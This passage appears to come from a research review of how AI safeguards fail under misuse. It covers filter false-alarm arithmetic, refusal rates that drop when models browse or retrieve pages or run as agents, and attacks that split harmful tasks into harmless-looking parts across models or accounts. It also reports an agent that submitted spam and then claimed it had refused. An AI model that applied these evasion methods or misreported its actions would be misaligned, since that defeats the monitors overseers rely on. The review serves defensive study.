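The provider could make the filter less sensitive. To keep the chance of a false alarm over n steps at α, it can set each step's false-alarm rate to α/n (the Bonferroni correction) or to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n) (the Šidák correction), which comes from solving the formula above for f. For a 1% chance over 1,000 steps, both give about 0.001% per step, one-fiftieth of the rate in the table. The seven-part task then has a 0.007% chance of being flagged, and the filter will also miss more steps that are openly harmful.

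*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) compares both corrections with a procedure calibrated on the whole monitoring period. In simulations, that procedure detected substantially more real changes while still controlling false alarms. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents, controlling the false-alarm rate over a whole run instead of at each step. But it is designed to flag runs that will fail at their task, and misuse may be harder to detect.

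The 39% figure rests on a strong assumption, that false alarms at different steps are independent. With the same average rate of 0.05% per step, the chance of at least one flag in a 1,000-step task could be as low as 0.05%, if the filter flags either every step of a task or none, or as high as 50%, if no task gets more than one flag. The true chance is probably well below 39%, because false alarms cluster by subject and because a classifier that processes the earlier conversation again at each step will tend to give the same result.

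Suppose all the false alarms come from the 1% of tasks that involve microbiology, where the filter flags 5% of steps. The average is still 0.05%. Only 1% of 1,000-step tasks now set off an alarm, but these include practically every task of that length in microbiology. A seven-part harmful task in that field has a 30% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.35% if every step were flagged at the average rate. When false alarms are correlated in this way, most users see fewer of them and the defender catches more harmful tasks in that field, but the alarms fall on the same researchers who lose most from a limit on leakage.

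### Testing the premises

OpenAI argues that long tasks favour the defender, using the same arithmetic with a higher detection rate. If the filter flags 5% of harmful steps, an attack that takes 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of being flagged at least once. The disagreement is about how much each part reveals of the attack's purpose.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 answered about 1% of their harmful biology questions when asked directly, but 48.3% of the parts after an automated attacker had split the questions up. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42%. Splitting hid much of the harmful purpose, but both models still left more than half of the parts unanswered, so it is too strong to say that the parts look exactly like ordinary steps. The more parts a question was split into, the more those parts resembled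 harmless questions.

Adding up suspicion scores across steps can reveal harm that is hard to detect in any single step. Suppose a monitor scores each step, and harmful steps score on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than harmless ones. For a single step, that gives an AUC of 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Over 100 independent steps, the gap between harmful and harmless totals grows a hundredfold but the random spread grows only tenfold, so the totals differ by two standard deviations and the AUC rises to 0.92. Over seven steps, it reaches only 0.65. If the individual steps carry no trace of harm, adding up scores doesn't help, and the monitor has to recognise what the steps make together.

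The attacker also needs the skill to combine the parts, which Glukhov and colleagues admit can be a serious obstacle. Any filter must permit single letters, for example, but a user who can put the letters of a secret recipe in order already knows the recipe. In the tests for *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, automated splitting often failed. Some parts lacked the context needed to answer them, and others repeated the forbidden question. Some of the original questions asked for a single fact and probably couldn't be split.

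Agents weaken this obstacle because they can plan the parts and combine them. The 2023 paper anticipated that a tool might combine permitted outputs into forbidden behaviour. The 2024 version instead says that the tool may not be able to, which was a fair assumption for an email program but is not for current agents.

In the cake task, the provider's own model assembles the parts, so a monitor that reads the trace can judge the whole recipe. In the mosaic argument, by contrast, the user assembles the parts in private. Brown and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker does this with a weak, unguarded model on their own computer.

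The defender needs memory to judge work spread over several sessions. Brown and colleagues give their defender a store of past queries and answers tied to a stable account, which removes the assumption of separate contexts as long as the user stays with one account. But in the 2024 version of the mosaic argument, the user can spread the parts over several accounts and several companies' models. In the example with faint traces, dividing the 100 steps evenly among ten accounts reduces the AUC for each account from 0.92 to 0.67, although any of the ten accounts might then reveal the work.

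## Experiments on browsing and retrieval

In several experiments, models that refused harmful requests in chat complied more often once they could read web pages, even though nobody had split up the task or tampered with the pages. The effect was large in small open models and much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. It mainly concerns refusal, the model's own layer of protection. The requests were openly harmful and the answers were text, so a chat product's classifiers would still have had plenty of material to examine.

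### The first comparisons

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question, and the model answers with those passages in its context. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without passages and 9.2% with them. About 5% of the sets of passages contained a harmful answer, but Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9% when the passages were safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe passages.

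In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let the models search for themselves. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without search, 68% with access to Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the open web, depending on the agent software. The margins of error were eight to ten points, so the Wikipedia drop alone is weak evidence, but refusals fell for all five models. In a separate test on a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop. Telling the agent to consider safety before searching and answering usually recovered only part of the loss.

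Agents that operate a browser seem to do even worse. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that plain harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time with GPT-4o in chat and 74% when it controlled a browser.

All these studies compare a chat model with a whole system. The agent in that system writes its own search query, picks a page, reads it and answers, and any of those steps could be the one that weakens the refusal.

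### Four ways to supply a page

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) designed an experimental method called AgentREVEAL to separate the steps. They took 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse, and used an automated search to find real web pages on the same subjects. GPT-4 graded each page from 1 to 5 for both relevance and stance. A stance of 1 means the page opposes the behaviour, and a 5 means it provides what the request asks for. The resulting dataset, HarmURLBench, has 1,405 pages, all with a relevance of at least 3.

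Nawal and colleagues then tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They chose the page in advance and stored a copy, so the models read the same text however it arrived. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | What happens | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The model gets only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Page pasted in | The request and the page's text arrive in one message | 2.47 |
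| Page fetched by tool | The model gets the request and a web address, fetches the page and answers | 2.66 |
| Fetch separated from request | The model fetches the page first, and the harmful request comes in the next message | 2.44 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% in the first condition to 47.1% in the third. Pasting the page into context accounted for 0.67 of the 0.86-point rise in the average score, and the tool call added the other 0.19. For three of the eight models, the difference between pasting and fetching was not statistically significant.

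Nawal and colleagues think that fetching a page for a harmful request commits the model to the task, which makes a later refusal less likely. Separating the two steps also gives the model a second chance to refuse, which could explain the reduction too. To test this, they added a harmless exchange before an ordinary fetch, which produced only about a third of the reduction that separation did. Separation didn't make the models less useful. On a small set of trivia questions, average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 85.0%.

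This remedy suits products in which the user pastes a link or selects a document. An agent that chooses its own pages needs the request to search, so it can't easily fetch the pages before receiving the request.

The increase also varied by subject. A quarter of the 320 behaviours are requests for copyrighted text, and the models mostly complied with those even without a page (3.14, compared with 3.30 with a fetched page). Excluding these requests, the averages would be about 1.4 with no page and 2.5 with a fetched page, a bigger rise than in the overall averages. Cybercrime had the largest increase, 1.50 points.

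### Pages that warn against the request

As expected, pages that provided what the request asked for raised the average compliance score, to 2.91. Pages that argued against the behaviour also raised it, to 2.25, or 25% above the score with no page. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write a false claim about the war in Ukraine into an encyclopedia article. After reading a fact-check that debunked the claim, it wrote the passage and added citations that weren't on the page.

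The 25% is a rise in the average score, on a scale that starts at 1, and doesn't mean that the models complied with 25% more requests. The effect was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. It may be smaller than 0.45 points, because for all four Qwen models tested, the difference between the averages lies above the paper's own confidence interval. For the largest Qwen model, the averages differ by +0.18, but the interval runs from −0.38 to +0.01. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the researchers found strongly opposed pages for only 281 of the 320 behaviours, so the averages may cover different sets of requests.

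When Nawal and colleagues replaced the pages with unrelated ones, the average harm score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. They conclude that a page weakens refusal if it is on the harmful subject, whatever its stance. But a model that has to base its answer on an unrelated page may report that the page doesn't help, which a judge could score as a refusal. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) counted refusals on safety grounds separately from replies that the documents lacked the information, and found that the second kind became more common as the documents became less relevant. Unrelated pages therefore appear safer partly because the model can't find the answer in them.

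### Does the harm come from the page or the model?

Nawal and colleagues claim that the harmful content in these answers comes from the model rather than the page. They studied two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, in the 54 cases where a warning page had raised the harm score. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. To sample what the models already knew, the researchers also had them answer without a page and with their refusals removed. In the 25 cases suitable for this comparison, the page-based answers usually resembled these samples more than they resembled the page.

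In a further test, the researchers replaced the pages' words specific to the harmful subject with neutral placeholders and left the warnings in. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability that an answer opened like a refusal was 83% with no page, 18% with the original warning page and 65% with the altered page. The subject matter seems to prompt the model to produce information it learned in training but would normally refuse to give.

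That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model that paraphrases a page also produces new three-word sequences. And in the 7-billion-parameter model, warning pages raised the score for 34.5% of the behaviours the model couldn't carry out well even with its refusals removed, but for only 15.6% of those it could. If the harm came from stored knowledge, the second figure should be higher. Nawal and colleagues reply that the model already scored high without a page on the subjects it knew, which left less room for a rise. That may be right, but the difference still wouldn't support their explanation.

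The tracing also covers only warning pages, which contain little harmful material to copy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also tested documents that do contain such material. They wrote 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and gave five open models either no documents, documents with the answer, related documents without it, or unrelated documents. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

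| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related, without answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The models gave the answer far more often when the documents contained it than when they had to rely on memory. Separate ratings of harmfulness followed a similar pattern. When the documents were related but lacked the answer, responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as with no documents, or less so. Responses were slightly more harmful for Phi and clearly more harmful only for Qwen.

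The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nawal and colleagues found no reliable effect of warning pages on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B, a modest effect on a small Phi model and a large one on Qwen-2.5-7B. They traced the source of the text only in Qwen models, the family in which Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found the effect. So the model's own knowledge is probably an important source in Qwen, but nobody has established this for the other models. An and colleagues read through examples from their tests and found that some models added their own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents, and some reworked harmless material, for instance turning an article on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting it.

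Pages that contain the answer do the most damage, so a filter on retrieved text is worth having. But it can't remove the whole effect if a fire-safety page or a fact-check is enough to weaken a refusal. A provider could block every page on a dangerous subject, but that would also block the safety warnings some users want to read.

### What the filters caught

Nawal and colleagues tried several filters using Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a general-purpose language model tuned to label text safe or unsafe under a written policy). When given only the pages, it flagged 18.8% of the pages most strongly opposed to the behaviour and 39.4% of the pages that provided what was requested. These rates are roughly what one would expect if many of the pages are harmless in themselves.

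Filtering the answers worked much better. The share of answers scoring 3 or more fell from 46.4% to 5.1% with a fetched page and from 24.6% to 3.6% without one, so the gap between the two conditions shrank from almost 22 points to 1.5. The filter's false-positive rate was 21–25% on the fetched-page answers and 7–9% on the others. All the requests in this test were harmful, so these false positives are presumably answers that GPT-4o had scored as safe enough, and they are weak evidence of how often the filter would interfere with honest users.

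The input filter, Llama Guard, did even better, flagging 97.1% of the harmful requests before the agent had opened anything. Adding the page to the request reduced this to 86.1%. So a product with an ordinary input classifier would have stopped nearly all these requests, and the rise from 1.80 to 2.66 shows how refusal changes when that classifier is missing or has failed.

The filter flags less when the request sounds innocent, as in the cake task. When the researchers kept the same pages but substituted a neutral request, the filter flagged none of the requests on their own and 35.0% of the requests paired with their pages. It also flagged none of 488 harmless pairs, so it wasn't flagging indiscriminately. The test didn't measure how many of the neutral requests would have produced a harmful answer, and a plain summary of a public page often isn't harmful. Still, the results suggest that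 the filter depends heavily on the user stating the harmful purpose.

Shortening the page helped less. In six of the models, replacing the page with a 400-word summary cut the rise in harm from 0.92 to 0.58 points, and giving them only the five most relevant excerpts cut it to 0.88.

### Deep research agents

A deep research agent plans an investigation, searches the web over many steps and writes a report. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an open agent of this kind, WebThinker, with 313 harmful requests. They sent requests without jailbreaks, first to the underlying model and then to the agent built on it.

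With QwQ-32B as the underlying model, the share of answers without typical refusal phrases rose from 7% in chat to 49% in the agent. The share that a language model judged to be non-refusals rose from 0% to 42%. Across the seven models compared, that share rose from 0–1% in chat to 10–63% in the agent.

The two measures can differ greatly. For Qwen2.5-7B as an agent, 87% of answers lacked refusal phrases, but the judge counted only 32% as non-refusals. Searching for refusal phrases can also count compliance as refusal. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a browser agent that submitted spam and then said in its final reply that it couldn't help submit it. That case involved injected instructions, but a score based on the reply would be just as wrong in a misuse test.

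One of the two causes Chen and colleagues propose is that the agent software assigns the model a professional role, such as planner or writing assistant. Adding a role description to harmful requests raised the share the model didn't refuse from about 10% to between 13% and 22%. When the researchers instead gave each role its own task derived from the request, the share was between 51% and 76%. This second test also changed the wording of the request, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the role.

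The other proposed cause is that the harm builds up over many steps. The researchers trained two linear probes on the model's activations, one to detect harmful content and one to detect refusal. While the agent was gathering web material, the harm probe gave roughly neutral readings. By the writing stage it detected clear harm, but the refusal probe did not detect refusal. The model appears to represent the text as harmful at that stage and keep writing anyway.

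A separate comparison adds the parts of the agent one at a time, again with QwQ-32B.

| Setup | Share of non-refusals |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% |
| With a role description | 16% |
| With a role description and web access | 19% |
| With a role description, web access and long examples | 23% |
| Full agent | 42% |

The starting figure conflicts with the 0% that the same paper reports elsewhere for the judge, so the first increase is uncertain. Web access added only three points, and the largest increase came with the full multi-step process. When the researchers removed web search from the full agent, it refused about as often, but their score for the depth and usefulness of its reports fell from 2.31 to 1.71. Browsing mostly supplied this agent with material, and the way the software organised the work reduced refusals more than browsing did.

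This seems to contradict Nawal and colleagues, who found that the page itself caused most of the decline in safety, but the experiments differed. Their models had to base an answer on a page that someone had chosen for its relevance. WebThinker's searches could return anything, and its role descriptions had already weakened refusal before the first search.

Chen and colleagues also used their harm probe as a defence. It checked each stage's output and stopped the agent after six warnings, which reduced the judge's figure from 42% to 5%. They warn that it may also stop harmless research, and a serious medical or security report could easily set off six warnings.

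### Tools without a page

Setting a model up as an agent can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even before it reads any outside content. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% of the same requests when its prompt also contained an agent's instructions and a list of tools.

Pan and colleagues blame the format of the tool list. Agent software usually describes tools in JSON, a structured notation for data. The researchers measured how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests along the direction associated with refusal. The AUC was 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with the tool list. Rewriting the list as plain text raised it to 0.885, but keeping the format and replacing the words with nonsense gave only 0.776. They suggest that training has taught models to treat this format as a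 cue to call a tool.

The format can't explain the rise that Nawal and colleagues measured when they pasted a page into the prompt, because the model used no tools either in that condition or in the one without a page. It could explain some of the extra 0.19 points when the model fetched the page. But the separated fetch used the same tool and scored no higher than pasting, so the format is probably only one of several causes.

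### Commercial and newer models

The effects are smaller in most commercial models. Outside copyright, warning pages raised the harm score by 0.07 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini and by 0.09 for GPT-4, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separating the fetch from the request reduced harm in five of the six closed systems that Nawal and colleagues tested, but increased it in DeepSeek-V3. Some of these models also refused before searching. When models could choose whether to fetch a page for a harmful request, o4-mini fetched one 1.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7%, and the smallest Qwen model 85.1%.

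Tests on models from 2026 are scarce. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in WebThinker, and the judge's figure rose from 0% to 10%, far less than for QwQ-32B. Their score for the depth and usefulness of answers rose from 1.69 to 1.99, compared with 2.31 for QwQ-32B. The level of that score is a poor guide to how much harm the agent adds, because GPT-5.4 scored 1.69 even when the judge classed all its answers as refusals.

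Pan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini 176 harmful tasks to carry out with tools. The models refused only 40.3% and 38.6% of them. These rates are low for recent commercial models, but the drop from chat is unknown because there are no chat results for the same tasks. When the models first judged each request, with the tools described in plain text, the rates rose to 79.5% and 57.4%. GPT-5.4-mini refused even more tasks (66.4%) when it made the same check with the tools still in JSON, but it handled fewer tasks correctly overall. The format therefore seems to matter less for that model than for Llama.

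None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and might have led to a ban. Partly for this reason, independent researchers work mostly with small open models, which have weaker safety training, so the results probably overstate how far refusal rates fall in the best commercial agents.

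### Harm scores and real help

Most of these results also depend on one language model scoring another. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was lower among the three guard models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used as judges, with pairwise kappas from 0.47 to 0.66. A judge that is too harsh or too lenient in every condition has little effect on comparisons between conditions. A judge whose scores depended on style would distort them more, because answers based on a web page tend to look different from answers without one. Nawal and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

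A high harm score also doesn't mean the user gained much. A score of 5 means the model did what the request asked, even if the answer was wrong or easy to find elsewhere. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the answer, it was in a Wikipedia article that the user could have opened. When a warning page prompts a small open model to write from memory, the user could have got the same material from a copy of that model with its refusals removed. Neither case measures misuse uplift, which is how much more of a harmful task someone completes with a strong guarded model than with a weak unguarded one. The deep research reports come closer, because searching made them more detailed, but Chen and colleagues scored the text, not what a reader could do with it.

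## Experiments on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

An ordinary input filter would have stopped most of the openly harmful requests in the browsing experiments. It would miss a harmful task split into parts, because each part looks harmless. In tests on models that refuse almost every openly harmful request, splitting raised the success rate from close to zero to roughly half. But these tests used exam questions and simulated office work, and it is harder to tell how much help a real attacker would get.

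### Combining a strong model with a weak one

Suppose a rival baker wants the secret cake recipe. A strong, guarded model could work it out but refuses. The rival also has a small model running on their own computer, with its refusals removed, that would comply but knows too little about baking. The rival can ask the strong model harmless questions about moist sponges and cream fillings, then leave the small model the easier task of turning the answers into the recipe.

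Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this division of labour on several tasks, including writing useful programs that contain a deliberate security flaw. On that task, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time, or 3% when it split the task and did all the parts itself. The two models together succeeded 43% of the time, so the gain came from combining them and not from splitting the task. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus.

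These numbers are rough because Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked. Brown and colleagues point out that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the published examples, so the examples are useless for measuring how well splitting gets around a refusal.

### Measuring misuse uplift

Brown and colleagues calculate misuse uplift as

misuse uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

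If the weak model gets 25% of the questions right by itself and 50% with the strong model's help, the uplift is 25 percentage points. Easy questions can't show uplift, because the weak model answers them alone. Questions that the strong model answers without refusing don't test its safeguards. This is a problem with WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions.

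The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 for which three strong models that did not refuse them gave the same answer, and narrowed these to the 1,227 that Claude Sonnet refused. From these they selected 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. (The paper's appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, so the starting number is uncertain.) A model's score on the 50 questions has a correlation of 0.94 with its general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions.

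The table shows the percentage of the 50 questions that each attack got right. Attackers could query the strong model up to twelve times per question, and the weak model was Qwen2.5-7B. The improved version of splitting uses more parts and a weak model trained to choose them better.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split | Split, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
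| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Compared with asking directly, splitting helps most with the models that refuse most. These models have the most knowledge left to extract, and they still answer many of the parts, nearly half in GPT-5's case. o3-mini already answered most of the questions correctly when asked directly, so splitting could add little. On questions that the strong model answers willingly, splitting lowered accuracy, so the gain comes from getting around refusals rather than from the extra computing.

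Splitting clearly outperforms jailbreaks only on GPT-5 and o3. Brown and colleagues report that it also does better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the best jailbreak scored slightly higher in their results. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points are weak evidence.

The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped. Refusals count as wrong answers, so GPT-5's score on direct questions is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-7B alone scores near 25%, and it scored 28–33% when it answered the parts itself. GPT-5's answers therefore added roughly 15 to 20 points. Even after splitting, attackers got fewer right answers with GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with any other model in the table, so refusal training still gives some protection.

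Uplift also depends on the weak model, which an attacker can replace with a better one. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open models, which anyone can download. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% alone to 71% with GPT-5's help, though its score alone was low partly because it refused some questions. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without GPT-5, an uplift of zero. On this test, Qwen3-235B alone is more useful to an attacker than the small Qwen model and GPT-5 together. An attacker who has it doesn't need GPT-5, so safeguards on GPT-5 can't limit what that attacker does.

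Another weakness is that Brown and colleagues treat an answer as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it. Models trained on similar text can share mistakes, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions, so some of the measured success may come from reproducing a common error. Multiple-choice questions also show the attacker the right answer among a few wrong ones, which wouldn't happen in a real project. The uplift was smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

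### Agents that carry out the parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests splitting on agents that do the work themselves. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated office with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat system. Tasks include falsifying an audit trail and altering invoices. Most of the scoring uses fixed rules to check the state of the office's systems afterwards, and GPT-4o judges the rest. A task succeeds only if it passes every check.

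The researchers built the tasks from a catalogue of 335 neutral operations, such as inserting rows into a database table, that become harmful only with particular values. For example, inserting a backdated row into an audit log falsifies the log. GPT-4o then split each task so that no single instruction would contain both the operation and the value that makes it harmful. This produced 1,522 parts, about six per task.

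Three guard models, given each part separately, labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. A human annotator checked 150 parts and agreed with the models' labels 95–99% of the time. The labels were therefore mostly right for the individual parts, as in the mosaic argument. Each model flagged roughly 41 to 53 parts, so a provider that stopped every task at its first flag would stop at most about a fifth of the tasks.

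The next table compares agents given the whole task with agents given the parts one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each part. Only the changes in the office's systems carried over. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any part of it.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
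|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The two newest closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused split tasks more often than their smaller counterparts and completed fewer of them. The additional refusals explain only part of the drop in completions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 20 points fewer than GPT-5-mini but refused only 11 points more, and Opus 5 completed 25 points fewer than Haiku but refused only 8 points more. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to overthinking. Across all seven agents, at least two thirds of the failures on split tasks came from mistakes such as malformed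 database commands, which are not a dependable safeguard.

Each part in this test changes the same office systems, and the harm is complete when the last part is finished. Nobody has to combine any answers. That step is still an obstacle in the biology questions, where someone or something has to reason from the partial answers to the forbidden one.

DecompBench probably overstates how well splitting works on an arbitrary goal, because its designers chose tasks that split cleanly. They also tested agents on MT-AgentRisk, an existing collection of 365 agent tasks not designed for splitting. Splitting these tasks cut GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46% to 24% and raised its success rate from 33% to 49%. This 16-point rise in success is still substantial, but much smaller than the rise from 0% to 68% in DecompBench.

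It is also unclear how much a guarded model adds to what an attacker could do with an unguarded one. To show that the tasks are hard, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them whole to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and it completed none. But that is a small model from 2024, and GLM-5.3, which is also free to download, completed more of the split tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. An attacker who removed GLM-5.3's refusals might be able to do much of this work without a guarded model or any splitting.

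### When an agent does the splitting

In the experiments so far, an attacker splits the task to get around a refusal. An orchestrator, an agent that plans a job and delegates it to subagents, splits tasks as part of its ordinary work. This gives the defender two advantages over the attacker's case. The orchestrator has normally read the user's whole request and can refuse it, and all the parts belong to one trace. However, the subagents may know no more about the whole task than a model that receives one of the attacker's fragments.

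*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from OS-Blind, a set of 300 computer tasks in which users make innocent requests. The harm comes from the surroundings, such as a phishing page, or from carrying out the request, such as emailing a document that contains passwords. Because the users intend no harm, the results bear on misuse only indirectly.

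Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. When GPT-5 planned the work and Sonnet operated the screen, the figure was 92.7%. With Sonnet in both roles it was about 91%, so the switch to GPT-5 as planner can't explain the rise. The extra steps might explain some of it, because Sonnet alone had 15 steps per task and the pair had up to 25.

A more direct test used 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone but had never refused when working in the pair. When Ding and colleagues gave Sonnet the original requests again, it caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks. When they replaced each request with the orchestrator's full list of subtasks, it caused harm in 79.1%. Since Sonnet could see all the steps, Ding and colleagues conclude that the list obscured the user's intention. When they had Sonnet reconstruct the request from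 the list and then act on its reconstruction, it caused harm in 86.1%.

They picked these tasks because the two setups behaved differently on them, so the effect is probably smaller on tasks in general. Still, a monitor that reads all the subtasks but not the user's request may miss what Sonnet missed.

GPT-5, as orchestrator, also refused less often when it had to delegate in smaller parts. On 80 of the tasks, it refused 5 when each part could have at most two steps, and 15 when it delegated the whole task at once. Ding and colleagues think writing out a complete plan makes the danger more visible. Sonnet, as the subagent, refused only one or two tasks whatever the size of the parts.

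*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing misuse, because the requests in its 30 scenarios are harmful. One model plans and another responds to the plan, without any real tools. With openly harmful requests, adding a planner raised compliance from 8.9% to 37.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 35.6% to 43.3% for DeepSeek. But compliance fell from 43.3% to 31.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 17.8% to 1.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a planner can evidently make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on which models fill the two roles.

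The planner reduced compliance mostly by refusing requests. Liu and colleagues reworded the harmful requests as routine business and sent them to GPT-4o-mini, which complied with 64.4%. With Claude Haiku as planner, GPT-4o-mini's compliance was 6.3% when Haiku refused and 78.6% when Haiku wrote out steps. The higher figure doesn't prove that the steps made GPT-4o-mini less careful, because Haiku presumably refused the most obviously harmful requests, and the remaining ones were more likely to get through in any setup.

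In the full planner setup, the second model's instructions also said that the planner had validated and approved the task. Telling the second model to evaluate the task independently sharply reduced compliance, and a developer can make that change by editing the instructions. The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons, because the model that judged the answers produced compliance rates 13 to 28 percentage points higher than two alternative judges did.

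Neither study tests the situation in the cake story, where a user hides a harmful goal behind an innocent request and an orchestrator with real tools splits the work. Ding and colleagues use tools in their experiments but don't include a malicious user. Liu and colleagues do include one, but their experiments involve no tools.

### From partial answers to real harm

No human attacker took part in any of these experiments. A small model combined the biology answers, and GPT-4o split the office tasks. Studies in which people take part, or experts judge what criminals could use, suggest that answers that do well on a test don't always give much practical help.

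For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with police and policy experts at the UK AI Security Institute. They sent 14 models sequences of twelve requests about romance scams, identity theft and impersonating executives. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and produced something ready to use in 5.6%.

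Innocent-sounding requests got more help than openly criminal ones. Mai and colleagues attribute this to decomposition, but they split both versions into the same stages, so the difference shows the effect of wording, not splitting. The 88.5% is an average over both versions and would be lower for the innocent-sounding requests alone. The requests were also fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster would adapt them to the model's answers.

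People may also fail to get the most out of the models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult written and computer-based biology problems. Those with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. An attacker who has to choose the questions and combine the answers could lose some of the benefit in the same way.

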